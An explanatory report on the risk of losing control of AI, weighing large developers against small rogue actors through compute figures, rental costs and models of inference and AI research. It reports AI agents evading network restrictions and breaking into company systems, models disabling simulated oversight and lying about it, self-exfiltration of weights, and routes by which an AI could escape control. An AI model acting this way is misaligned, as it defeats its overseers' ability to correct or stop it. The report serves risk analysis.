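# Loss of control over AI: do large developers or small rogue actors pose the greater risk, and how much does compute decide it?

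## What does losing control of an AI mean, and why does compute matter?

Loss of control over AI means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, as The Korea Times recounts in *AI industry debate*. Governments and companies took up the subject much later, as developers began to build agents, which are running copies of an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser.

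Researchers who worry about losing control of AI disagree about where it would happen. Some fear it would happen at the few companies and governments with enough compute to run very large numbers of fast agents. (Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, comes mostly from specialised chips.) Others fear small groups that download or steal a capable model and run it without precautions.

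### How official bodies define it

A common starting point is the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), referred only to "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording distinguishes cases that people could still reverse from those they could not, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on that distinction. It adds that an irreversible loss of control could permanently marginalise humanity without causing extinction.

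Other bodies set the bar lower. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, uses similar terms in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describing humans as unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A US Senate bill from September 2025 sets the bar lower still by counting a system that behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). That would include many ordinary malfunctions. California already requires frontier developers to report loss of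 control incidents, yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) found no common and clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

Whether a real incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The UN panel's brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and people then halted the activity. Under the Safety Report's definition, this was not loss of control, because the operators regained control without extreme cost. Under the looser definitions, OpenAI arguably lost control for a time and then regained it. The panel takes a position between these two,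 treating the incident as a warning of one way control could be lost.

All of this concerns what researchers call active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines oversight. In passive loss of control, people stop meaningfully overseeing AI because they have come to rely on it for their decisions. The dispute about large and small actors is mostly about the active kind, although growing dependence on AI can make the active kind more likely.

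### What the Safety Report concluded

According to Bengio and colleagues, losing control of an AI would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity.

The capabilities that could let an AI escape human control include planning, deception, evading oversight, persuading people, recognising when it is being tested, and making working copies of itself. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. Researchers have seen simple versions of several in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, produced false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what experimenters had presented as its own code and weights.

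A harmful propensity can come from a person who designs or instructs a system to undermine control. The more common concern is misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. It can arise when the training goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In a passage of its brief quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN panel warns that better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour,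 since the system pursues the bad objective more effectively.

An AI's environment matters because it determines how important the systems it can access are, what resources it can reach and what actions it has permission to take. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to escape control, while an agent with access to a cloud computing account could create new computing resources or copy model weights elsewhere.

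In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". Agents still failed reliably on longer tasks and could not complete some of the steps that self-replication requires, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. Some of this evidence was already old, because the replication results charted in the report came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 (released in 2025) and GPT-4o (released in 2024). Bengio and colleagues also noted that the length of task an agent could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

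By September, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, was describing the OpenAI incident as a case in which a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". According to the Korea Times, Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, which weakens these cases as evidence about normal deployment but does little to restore the February judgement about capability. The panel gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might come.

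### Misuse, rogue actors and rogue AI

In ordinary misuse, the AI does what a harmful user wants. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. The harm was serious, but the hackers were in charge throughout. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

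A rogue actor is a person, or a human-led group or weak state, that runs a capable AI without precautions or with harmful intent. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside any human's control, wherever it is running, including in the data centre of the company that made it. A rogue actor can create a rogue AI through carelessness or on purpose.

Some people don't find the distinction between misuse and misalignment useful. In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a speaker drawing on research done at OpenAI argued that misusing an AI agent means telling it to act on its own, so the misuse then looks much like misalignment and the same monitoring would help catch both. The speaker proposed the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who leads them.

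That is a fair point for someone building a monitoring system, but whether a person or an AI is in charge still matters to a question about compute. A criminal using a chatbot needs only enough computing power for the crime and can usually buy it as an ordinary customer. An AI with no operator will stop running unless it keeps finding chips to run on.

### Four routes

According to the same talk, a misaligned AI poses a very different threat depending on whether it is on a lone server in the Bahamas, on an AI company's servers with a million users, or spread throughout a major military. These three cases and the careless or hostile small group make four routes to a loss of control, which differ in who was running the AI and on whose chips.

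| Route | Who runs the AI at the start | Whose compute it uses | How control could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a company | A leading AI developer | The developer's own or rented data centres | Agents get around the company's monitoring while they do its work |
| Inside a government project | A military, an intelligence service or a state laboratory | State or contractor data centres | Officials come to depend on a system that they can no longer correct |
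| A small group | A rogue actor with a downloaded or stolen model | A modest number of owned or rented chips | The group takes no precautions, or sets the AI loose deliberately |
| An AI on its own | Nobody, once it has left its operator | Chips that it rents, steals or hijacks | Copies keep running after people try to shut them down |

The companies and governments in the top two rows are well-resourced developers, meaning they can train frontier models (the most capable of their day) and run them on hundreds of thousands of AI chips or more. One route can lead to another. For example, someone might steal a model from a company and pass it to a small group, whose agent then escapes to other machines.

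### Training, weights and inference

Developers use training compute to make a model, and anyone who runs it afterwards uses inference compute. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is old by now, but it is a convenient example because Meta published figures that the leading companies mostly keep private.

The model consists of 405 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Meta made them open, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify them. Most frontier American models are closed, while many of the best Chinese ones are open, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the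 Near-Future Risks* estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months in recent years.

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip is the yardstick for computing fleets. At its peak, it performs about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. A fleet of 10,000 H100-equivalents has the peak computing power of 10,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains. One H100 at peak speed would have needed about 1,200 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which would cut the time to about four weeks at that speed. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work near their peak.

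Running the finished model takes far less compute. As a rule of thumb, a model of this type performs two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, or about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for this model. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, which is less than one second of an H100's peak output. The weights need more memory than one H100 has, so the model runs on a dozen or so chips, or on fewer if it is compressed.

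Running large numbers of agents takes a lot of compute. If 100,000 copies each produced 50 tokens a second around the clock, they would need about 4,000 H100s at peak speed, and several times as many in practice. A small group that downloads a model therefore doesn't have to train it, but still has to find its own chips for inference. A commenter on the 2025 essay *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open models* made this point and added the exception that worries people most, which is that a model would need only a trivial amount of inference to give clear instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help in correcting laboratory errors.

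### How the disagreement arose

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Asya Bergal, 2020) was an early statement of the fear of small actors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Bergal described a world in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe version. She thought this most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, if organisations are bad at keeping software secret, and if progress is limited more by software than by compute. It could also happen if the compute available to individuals grows quickly and unsafe AGI needs little more than existing techniques.

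Simple probability gives this fear some support. If each of *n* independent actors has a chance *p* of losing control in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That is about 10% for five companies at 2% each, and about 63% for a thousand small groups at 0.1% each. These inputs are invented, and real actors are not independent, since many would run the same model with the same flaws. The formula also treats losing control of an AI on one rented server as equal to losing control of one in the world's largest data centre.

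People who worry about large developers start from that difference in scale. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, as The Next Web reported in *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), and the companies there are competing to build stronger ones. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio said that these companies admit to catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and describe themselves as locked in a race. The essay on open models named this position "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem" in 2025, in order to refute it. Some writers fear both large developers and small rogue actors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang listed dependence on automation in militaries and companies, automated AI research that advances faster than its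 safeguards, and a lone individual who deliberately unleashes a powerful system.

The labs-only view would be right if an uncontrolled AI needed a great deal of compute for a long time to do the most dangerous things, such as improving itself through research or running an enormous workforce of agents. A small group with stolen weights would then lack the compute to do these things, and the large developers could use their lead to prepare defences. The opposing view would be right if a few dozen chips were enough for an AI to do irreversible damage, or to gain a foothold from which it could acquire more compute. The risk would then depend on the least careful holder of the weights, however well the large companies behaved.

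Both answers may change, because better software and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of any given capability. If a dangerous use needs a thousand times more compute than a small group can afford, halving its cost ten times would close the gap. Large developers would have the capability to themselves for a decade if each halving took a year, or for five years if each took six months. They have no such lead in uses that already run on a few rented chips.

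## Who has the compute today?

Few AI companies say how many chips they have. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates them from chip makers' revenue, financial filings, analysts' reports and the electrical power of data centres. In 2026 it published separate estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them. The two differ a lot because some of the leading developers own almost no chips.

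Both sets are in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e.

### Who owns the chips

Five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total and mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta owned about a tenth, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned a little over a third. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

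The companies' combined share is more certain than the split between them. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has told investors that its five largest customers account for slightly more than half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and each company's spending on buildings and equipment. It also estimates that CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI cloud companies, owned about 850,000 H100e, or 4% of the total.

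These figures cover all the chips manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e. Fewer were running, since new chips can wait weeks or months for a server or a power supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter, which gives about 16 million H100e in operation, while a delay of two quarters would give 12 million. The 16 million figure seems the better guess, because CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months and had cut the time to weeks by late that year.

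The total has grown a lot since then. Manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, and Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's compute grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year. That implies about 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, most of which should be running by now. The estimates for individual developers stop at December 2025, so their shares have to be calculated for that date.

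### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute is used by the five developers that probably have the most. The estimates cover all the compute each developer uses for research, training and inference, whether it owns or rents the chips.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | H100e, December 2024 |
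|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% | 386,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% | 420,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% | 209,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% | 248,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% | 203,000 |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% | 1,466,000 |

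Together the five used about 38% of the compute in operation. Their share was about 31% if all 20 million H100e were running, and closer to half if only 12 million were.

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips, using the power that each type of Nvidia server draws and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, came to 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first.

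OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of compute. A competitor's guess is weak evidence, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill, at 42% of OpenAI's, suggests a smaller fleet. But a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips from both Amazon and Google. A total of around a million H100e is plausible.

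The DeepMind and Meta estimates depend on how their parent companies divide their chips, which neither discloses in detail. Epoch AI starts from the 5 million H100e that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said only that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind's true share could be between a third and two-thirds, so it may well have had more compute than OpenAI. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are in two large data centres in Memphis whose size is well known. The documentation has a slightly higher central figure for SpaceXAI (635,000) than the announcement.

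### Landlords and tenants

OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. These cloud companies can turn a developer away or shut down the machines it uses. If OpenAI lost control of agents in an Oracle data centre, Oracle would have physical access to the chips. DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies, so they are less subject to this outside check.

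It isn't clear how effective the check would be. A cloud company would have to notice the problem, or believe someone who reported it, and then act against its own commercial interests. For Oracle, that could mean acting against OpenAI, its largest cloud customer.

Chips can also pass quickly from one developer to another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 280,000 H100e. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for another 110,000 chips from October. Both developers are renting from a competitor, and a count of the chips SpaceX owns would badly overstate what its own AI lab can use.

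### The other 62%

About 10 million of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 were outside the five labs. There is no full breakdown, but the estimates for Google and Meta account for a large part. Together those two companies had about 2.7 million H100e of working chips that they did not give to their AI labs. Both used some of these to choose adverts and recommend content. Google also used them for products such as search and translation, and rented many to cloud customers. (One of those customers was Anthropic, so there is some overlap with the table.)

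Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total. Including them would raise that total by a quarter, at a high estimate. Tesla reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100 chips for training in September 2025. Nvidia made 15% of its data centre revenue that year from what it calls sovereign AI, national projects outside the United States that governments promote and companies mostly own. Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

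Small groups own very little of the world's compute. The hyperscalers had 71% of it and the five labs used 38%, so even if the hyperscalers had supplied every chip the labs used, they would have had a third of the world total left over. Large companies therefore also control most of the compute outside the labs, and a small group's access depends on how easily it can rent some.

### What a small group can rent

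Renting a few chips is easy and fairly cheap. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks prices at 75 providers for the research firm AIMultiple. In November 2026 the median price of an H100 was $3.92 an hour on demand, or $3.26 for customers who reserved it in advance. At those prices, a month of 730 hours would cost:

| Fleet | On demand | Reserved | Share of 16 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
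| 8 H100s (one typical server) | $23,000 | $19,000 | 0.00005% |
| 1,000 H100s | $2.9 million | $2.4 million | 0.006% |
| 10,000 H100s | $28.6 million | $23.8 million | 0.06% |

A small business or a few well-paid individuals could afford the smallest fleet. A successful criminal group could pay for the middle one, at least for a while, and a well-funded start-up or a weak state could pay for the largest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 170 times as much compute as the largest fleet.

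Actual bills vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that Lium, one of the cheapest sellers in the index, charged a median of $1.79 an hour for an H100, while Amazon charged $5.97 for blocks that customers pay for in advance. At those prices, eight chips would cost between about $10,000 and $35,000 for a month. Customers who let the seller interrupt their work typically pay a little over half the normal price.

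Newer chips can be better value. Nvidia's B300 costs $5.02 an hour reserved but counts as about 2.5 H100e, or about $2 per H100e-hour. A group that could get enough of them would pay less than $1.5 million a month for the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

Getting enough chips is difficult. Sarı found that sellers marked only 10% of B300 listings and 30% of H100 listings as available, although the stock of many others was unknown. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that H100 rental prices had risen by 40% and that customers were rushing to secure chips. In May the think tank CNAS (2026) said that chip production was limiting how fast anyone could build AI data centres. Even very large customers pay a lot. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour, more than the median on-demand price of a B300. A small group can probably find one server within a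 day, but to get 10,000 chips at once it would have to compete with companies that spend billions.

Cloud sellers could also turn away a rogue actor if they knew who it was, but there is little public evidence on how well they check. Some ask for proof of identity. The International AI Safety Report listed these checks among the steps that AI agents had failed to get past on their own, though a person with real or stolen documents has a better chance of passing them.

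The closest evidence comes from chip exports, where checks have failed on a large scale even though sellers face criminal penalties. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of American export controls. Most of these chips appear to have gone through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

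When a customer rents chips instead of buying them, the chips stay in the seller's building and the seller can end the contract. But if smugglers can get hundreds of thousands of chips past their suppliers, a customer can probably rent eight for a month without much difficulty. A group that one company refuses can try dozens of others. Sellers are more likely to ask questions about an order for thousands of chips, which is worth millions of dollars and may need a negotiated contract.

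### Is the gap widening?

Compute probably became more concentrated in 2025. The five developers' combined compute grew about 4.2 times, while the world's stock roughly tripled. If the chips in operation grew at the same rate as the chips sold, the five developers' share rose from about 27% to 38%. Anthropic's compute grew the most, nearly six times, and SpaceXAI's grew the least, three times.

The figures for 2024 are uncertain, though. Epoch AI calls its assumption about DeepMind's share in that year a "fairly unprincipled guess". For OpenAI, the method based on cloud spending gives about 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, well above the figure in the table. By that method, OpenAI's compute only slightly more than tripled in 2025, hardly faster than the world's compute grew.

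Evidence from 2026 indicates that the largest developers are still increasing their lead in compute. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about four times as much compute by the end of the year, while the world's total would grow roughly threefold.

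World growth may since have fallen short of that. The total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but it grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Growth in the amount of new compute that manufacturers sell each quarter has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

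OpenAI and Anthropic used about 18% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, their share would double in about 19 months. They could not keep this up for long, because they would soon be using most of the world's chips and could then grow only as fast as manufacturers made more. The industry's spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a much faster build-out would be hard to pay for unless AI also sped up economic growth.

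Counting in H100e may understate the lead of whoever has the newest chips. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the speed of connections between chips, and Nvidia has improved both. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing speed grew 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, supplied half of the world's peak speed but about 73% of its capacity to run agents, according to a Russian news report on the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These figures are modelled, and when the researchers tested one Blackwell system with a real model, it produced about half the predicted output. Still, Blackwell chips already made up most of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and they are among the hardest for small customers to find.

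Small groups have also lost some buying power. In 2024, an H100 on a one-year rental cost a little over $2 an hour, while a reserved one now costs $3.26. The two prices come from different surveys, but they suggest that a fixed budget now rents about a third fewer H100s. Small groups have fallen much further behind the largest developers, but they have lost much less in absolute terms, since 1,000 H100s can do as many calculations as in 2024 and can now run better models.

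## What would an uncontrolled AI need large amounts of compute for?

An AI outside its operators' control could use chips to run many copies of itself, to run them at faster than human speed, or to let each copy think for longer. It could also do AI research, which needs chips both for experiments and for the copies doing the research. With a thousand times as many chips, the AI could run a thousand times as many copies, but it couldn't make any one copy a thousand times faster or smarter. How much the extra chips help therefore depends on what the AI is trying to do.

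### Running many copies

The number of copies of an AI that can run at once is proportional to the number of chips. If one copy needs one H100e, a group with 1,000 H100e can run 1,000 copies, and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run about 1.74 million.

One chip can probably run more than one agent. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, meaning how many people's daily work its chips could do, counting only tasks that AI can already perform. At the time, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for GPT-5 to generate roughly 19 trillion tokens a day.

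The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give 80 million workers. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for each hour that a person would need, which would give between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

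Dividing by the number of chips gives about 15 workers per H100e, with an interval from just under 1 to about 600. The table applies this figure to three fleets and also shows the results if each agent needed 100 times more inference to perform well.

| Fleet | 1 agent per H100e | With 100 times more inference | 15 agents per H100e | With 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 8 | fewer than 1 | 120 | 1 |
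| 1,000 H100e | 1,000 | 10 | 15,000 | 150 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 17,400 | 26 million | 260,000 |

OpenAI's row assumes that every chip runs agents. Less than half of the company's compute went to inference in 2025, so to run this many agents it would have had to stop its training runs and turn away its customers.

In every column, OpenAI has about 1,740 times as many agents as the group with 1,000 H100e, but what the group could do depends on how many agents it has. With 15,000 agents it could work on thousands of targets at once, while with 10 it could manage one or two projects.

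*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat higher estimate of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. It divides OpenAI's daily tokens by the number that models use on a day's worth of AI research, and assumes that a future AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models. A small group could match the number of agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Those roughly 1,200 agents would have needed only about 80 H100e at 15 agents per chip, which would cost about $230,000 a month to rent.

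A large fleet of AI agents has its biggest advantage in work that divides easily. Ten times as many agents can send ten times as many fraudulent messages or probe ten times as many computer networks. They add less to a single project, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's agent teams as one technique that lets a single project use more compute at once, and suggests that such techniques will matter more if the supply of AI labour grows very quickly.

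### Running them faster than people think

At 50 tokens a second, a model produces text about six times as fast as a person thinks, by Epoch AI's measure. But it often uses many more tokens than a person would, so it may not finish six times sooner. If a task takes a person an hour and GPT-5 between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, one copy would need between half an hour and five and a half hours at that speed. The AI can make up some of the time by working around the clock and splitting the task among several copies.

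Extra chips can speed up a single copy of a model, but only to a point. A model produces its tokens in order, each depending on those before it, and the time it takes to read data from memory often limits its speed on long tasks. An operator can make a copy faster by spreading the model over more chips or letting fewer copies share each chip. Once those steps stop helping, more chips only let the operator run more copies, and making each copy faster requires newer chips or better software. A group with 1,000 good chips can probably run one copy about as fast as OpenAI can, but it can't run nearly as many fast copies at once.

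### Letting each copy think longer

Current models usually reason at length before they answer, and agents can try several approaches and check the results. Developers can improve performance by using more compute for these steps, a method researchers call inference scaling.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, gives a rule of thumb for its value in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) If an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, then:

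effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By this rule, letting a model think 100 times longer improves its performance about as much as 25 times more pre-training. The gain is largest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

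Extra compute eventually stops improving a model's performance. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* plots test scores against the number of tokens that models used, and finds that each extra token adds less until performance levels off. METR (2026) expects agents' gains from extra spending to flatten sooner than people's on most tasks. But the levelling-off point can change. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that newer models make better use of extra compute, so a larger compute budget widens the gap between them and older models. If a model's score is still rising when a test ends, the score understates what the model could do with more compute.

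### What stolen and open weights are worth

In the February 2025 Forethought essay, Ord drew a fairly reassuring conclusion about small actors. Press reports at the time suggested that larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains, so developers might get most new capabilities by running models for longer on each task. If the best models came to need 100 times more inference per task, a developer could run only 1% as many copies as it could of an equally capable model that didn't need the extra inference. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give people time to study them before they spread.

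A thief would face the same running costs. Ord approximates the compute that a model uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, C_post the compute for later stages of training, d the number of tasks that people give the model, and I the number of tokens it uses on each. With rough figures for a GPT-4-level model (N = 10^12, D = 10^13, I = 1,000), running the model uses more compute than pre-training it once it has done 10 billion tasks. If each task takes 100 times more tokens, that point comes after 100 million tasks. A thief avoids only ND and C_post, so Ord concluded that heavy inference makes stolen weights less valuable, and makes open-weight models both less useful and less dangerous.

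In October GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, published a revised version, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Ord writes that inference scaling would only "somewhat" lower the value of weights, mainly because some people don't need to run a model at scale. Someone who wants a few very good answers, for example on how to get a chemical or biological weapon, can use a very large amount of compute on each one. Inference scaling helps this person because it brings more models up to the level they need.

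Epoch AI's figures imply that one H100e can generate about 40 million GPT-5 tokens a day. At that rate, an eight-chip server, which rents for about $23,000 a month, could spend 10 billion tokens on one problem in about a month. That is 10,000 times the million tokens that GPT-5 might use on an hour-long task. The extra tokens might not help much, though. Ord notes in both versions that gains from inference often plateau, and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Unlike a large developer, a thief may not have the staff for that.

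The revised version also points out that inference, unlike training, can run in many separate places. That makes it harder for governments to control access to powerful AI by watching the largest data centres.

The way people run models in 2026 fits the cautious version better. The best performance has become more expensive, but any given level of performance has become cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising by 3 to 18 times a year, while the price of a given level of performance was falling by 5 to 10 times a year. Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, puts the fall at about 13 times a year since 2023. At that rate, a 100-fold inference burden would disappear in less than two years, and even at 5 times a year it would disappear in three.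 Epoch AI similarly replied to Ord that the burden might not last. Waiting for the price to fall would help a small group that needs a fixed level of capability, but not one that has to keep up with the best models.

The price American businesses paid per million tokens also fell, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to data from the payments company Ramp (Fortune, 2026). This is weaker evidence because part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, and a lower price per token doesn't mean a lower price per task if agents use more tokens.

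Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different problem for the argument. Agents have become more expensive to run partly because they now do bigger jobs, and a day's work takes more tokens than an hour's work, just as it takes a person more time. Up to the point where returns level off, an agent's cost stays at roughly the same fraction of a person's. This kind of growth in spending doesn't reduce the number of digital workers per chip. The table's columns with 100 times more inference are therefore a severe case, and probably a temporary one for any particular task.

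### Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

An AI that improved its own software could get much more out of the same chips. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would develop better AI systems at an accelerating pace on a fixed amount of hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could produce far more advanced AI within months.

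The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then, leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers add. Once AI does all the research, better software provides more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

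Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below that. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

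This calculation ignores any shortage of compute for experiments. Sceptics argue that machine learning is an empirical field in which researchers have to try ideas out, so a million AI researchers with too few chips would mostly be waiting in line. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the objection into a formula that economists use for factories:

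Y = [0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

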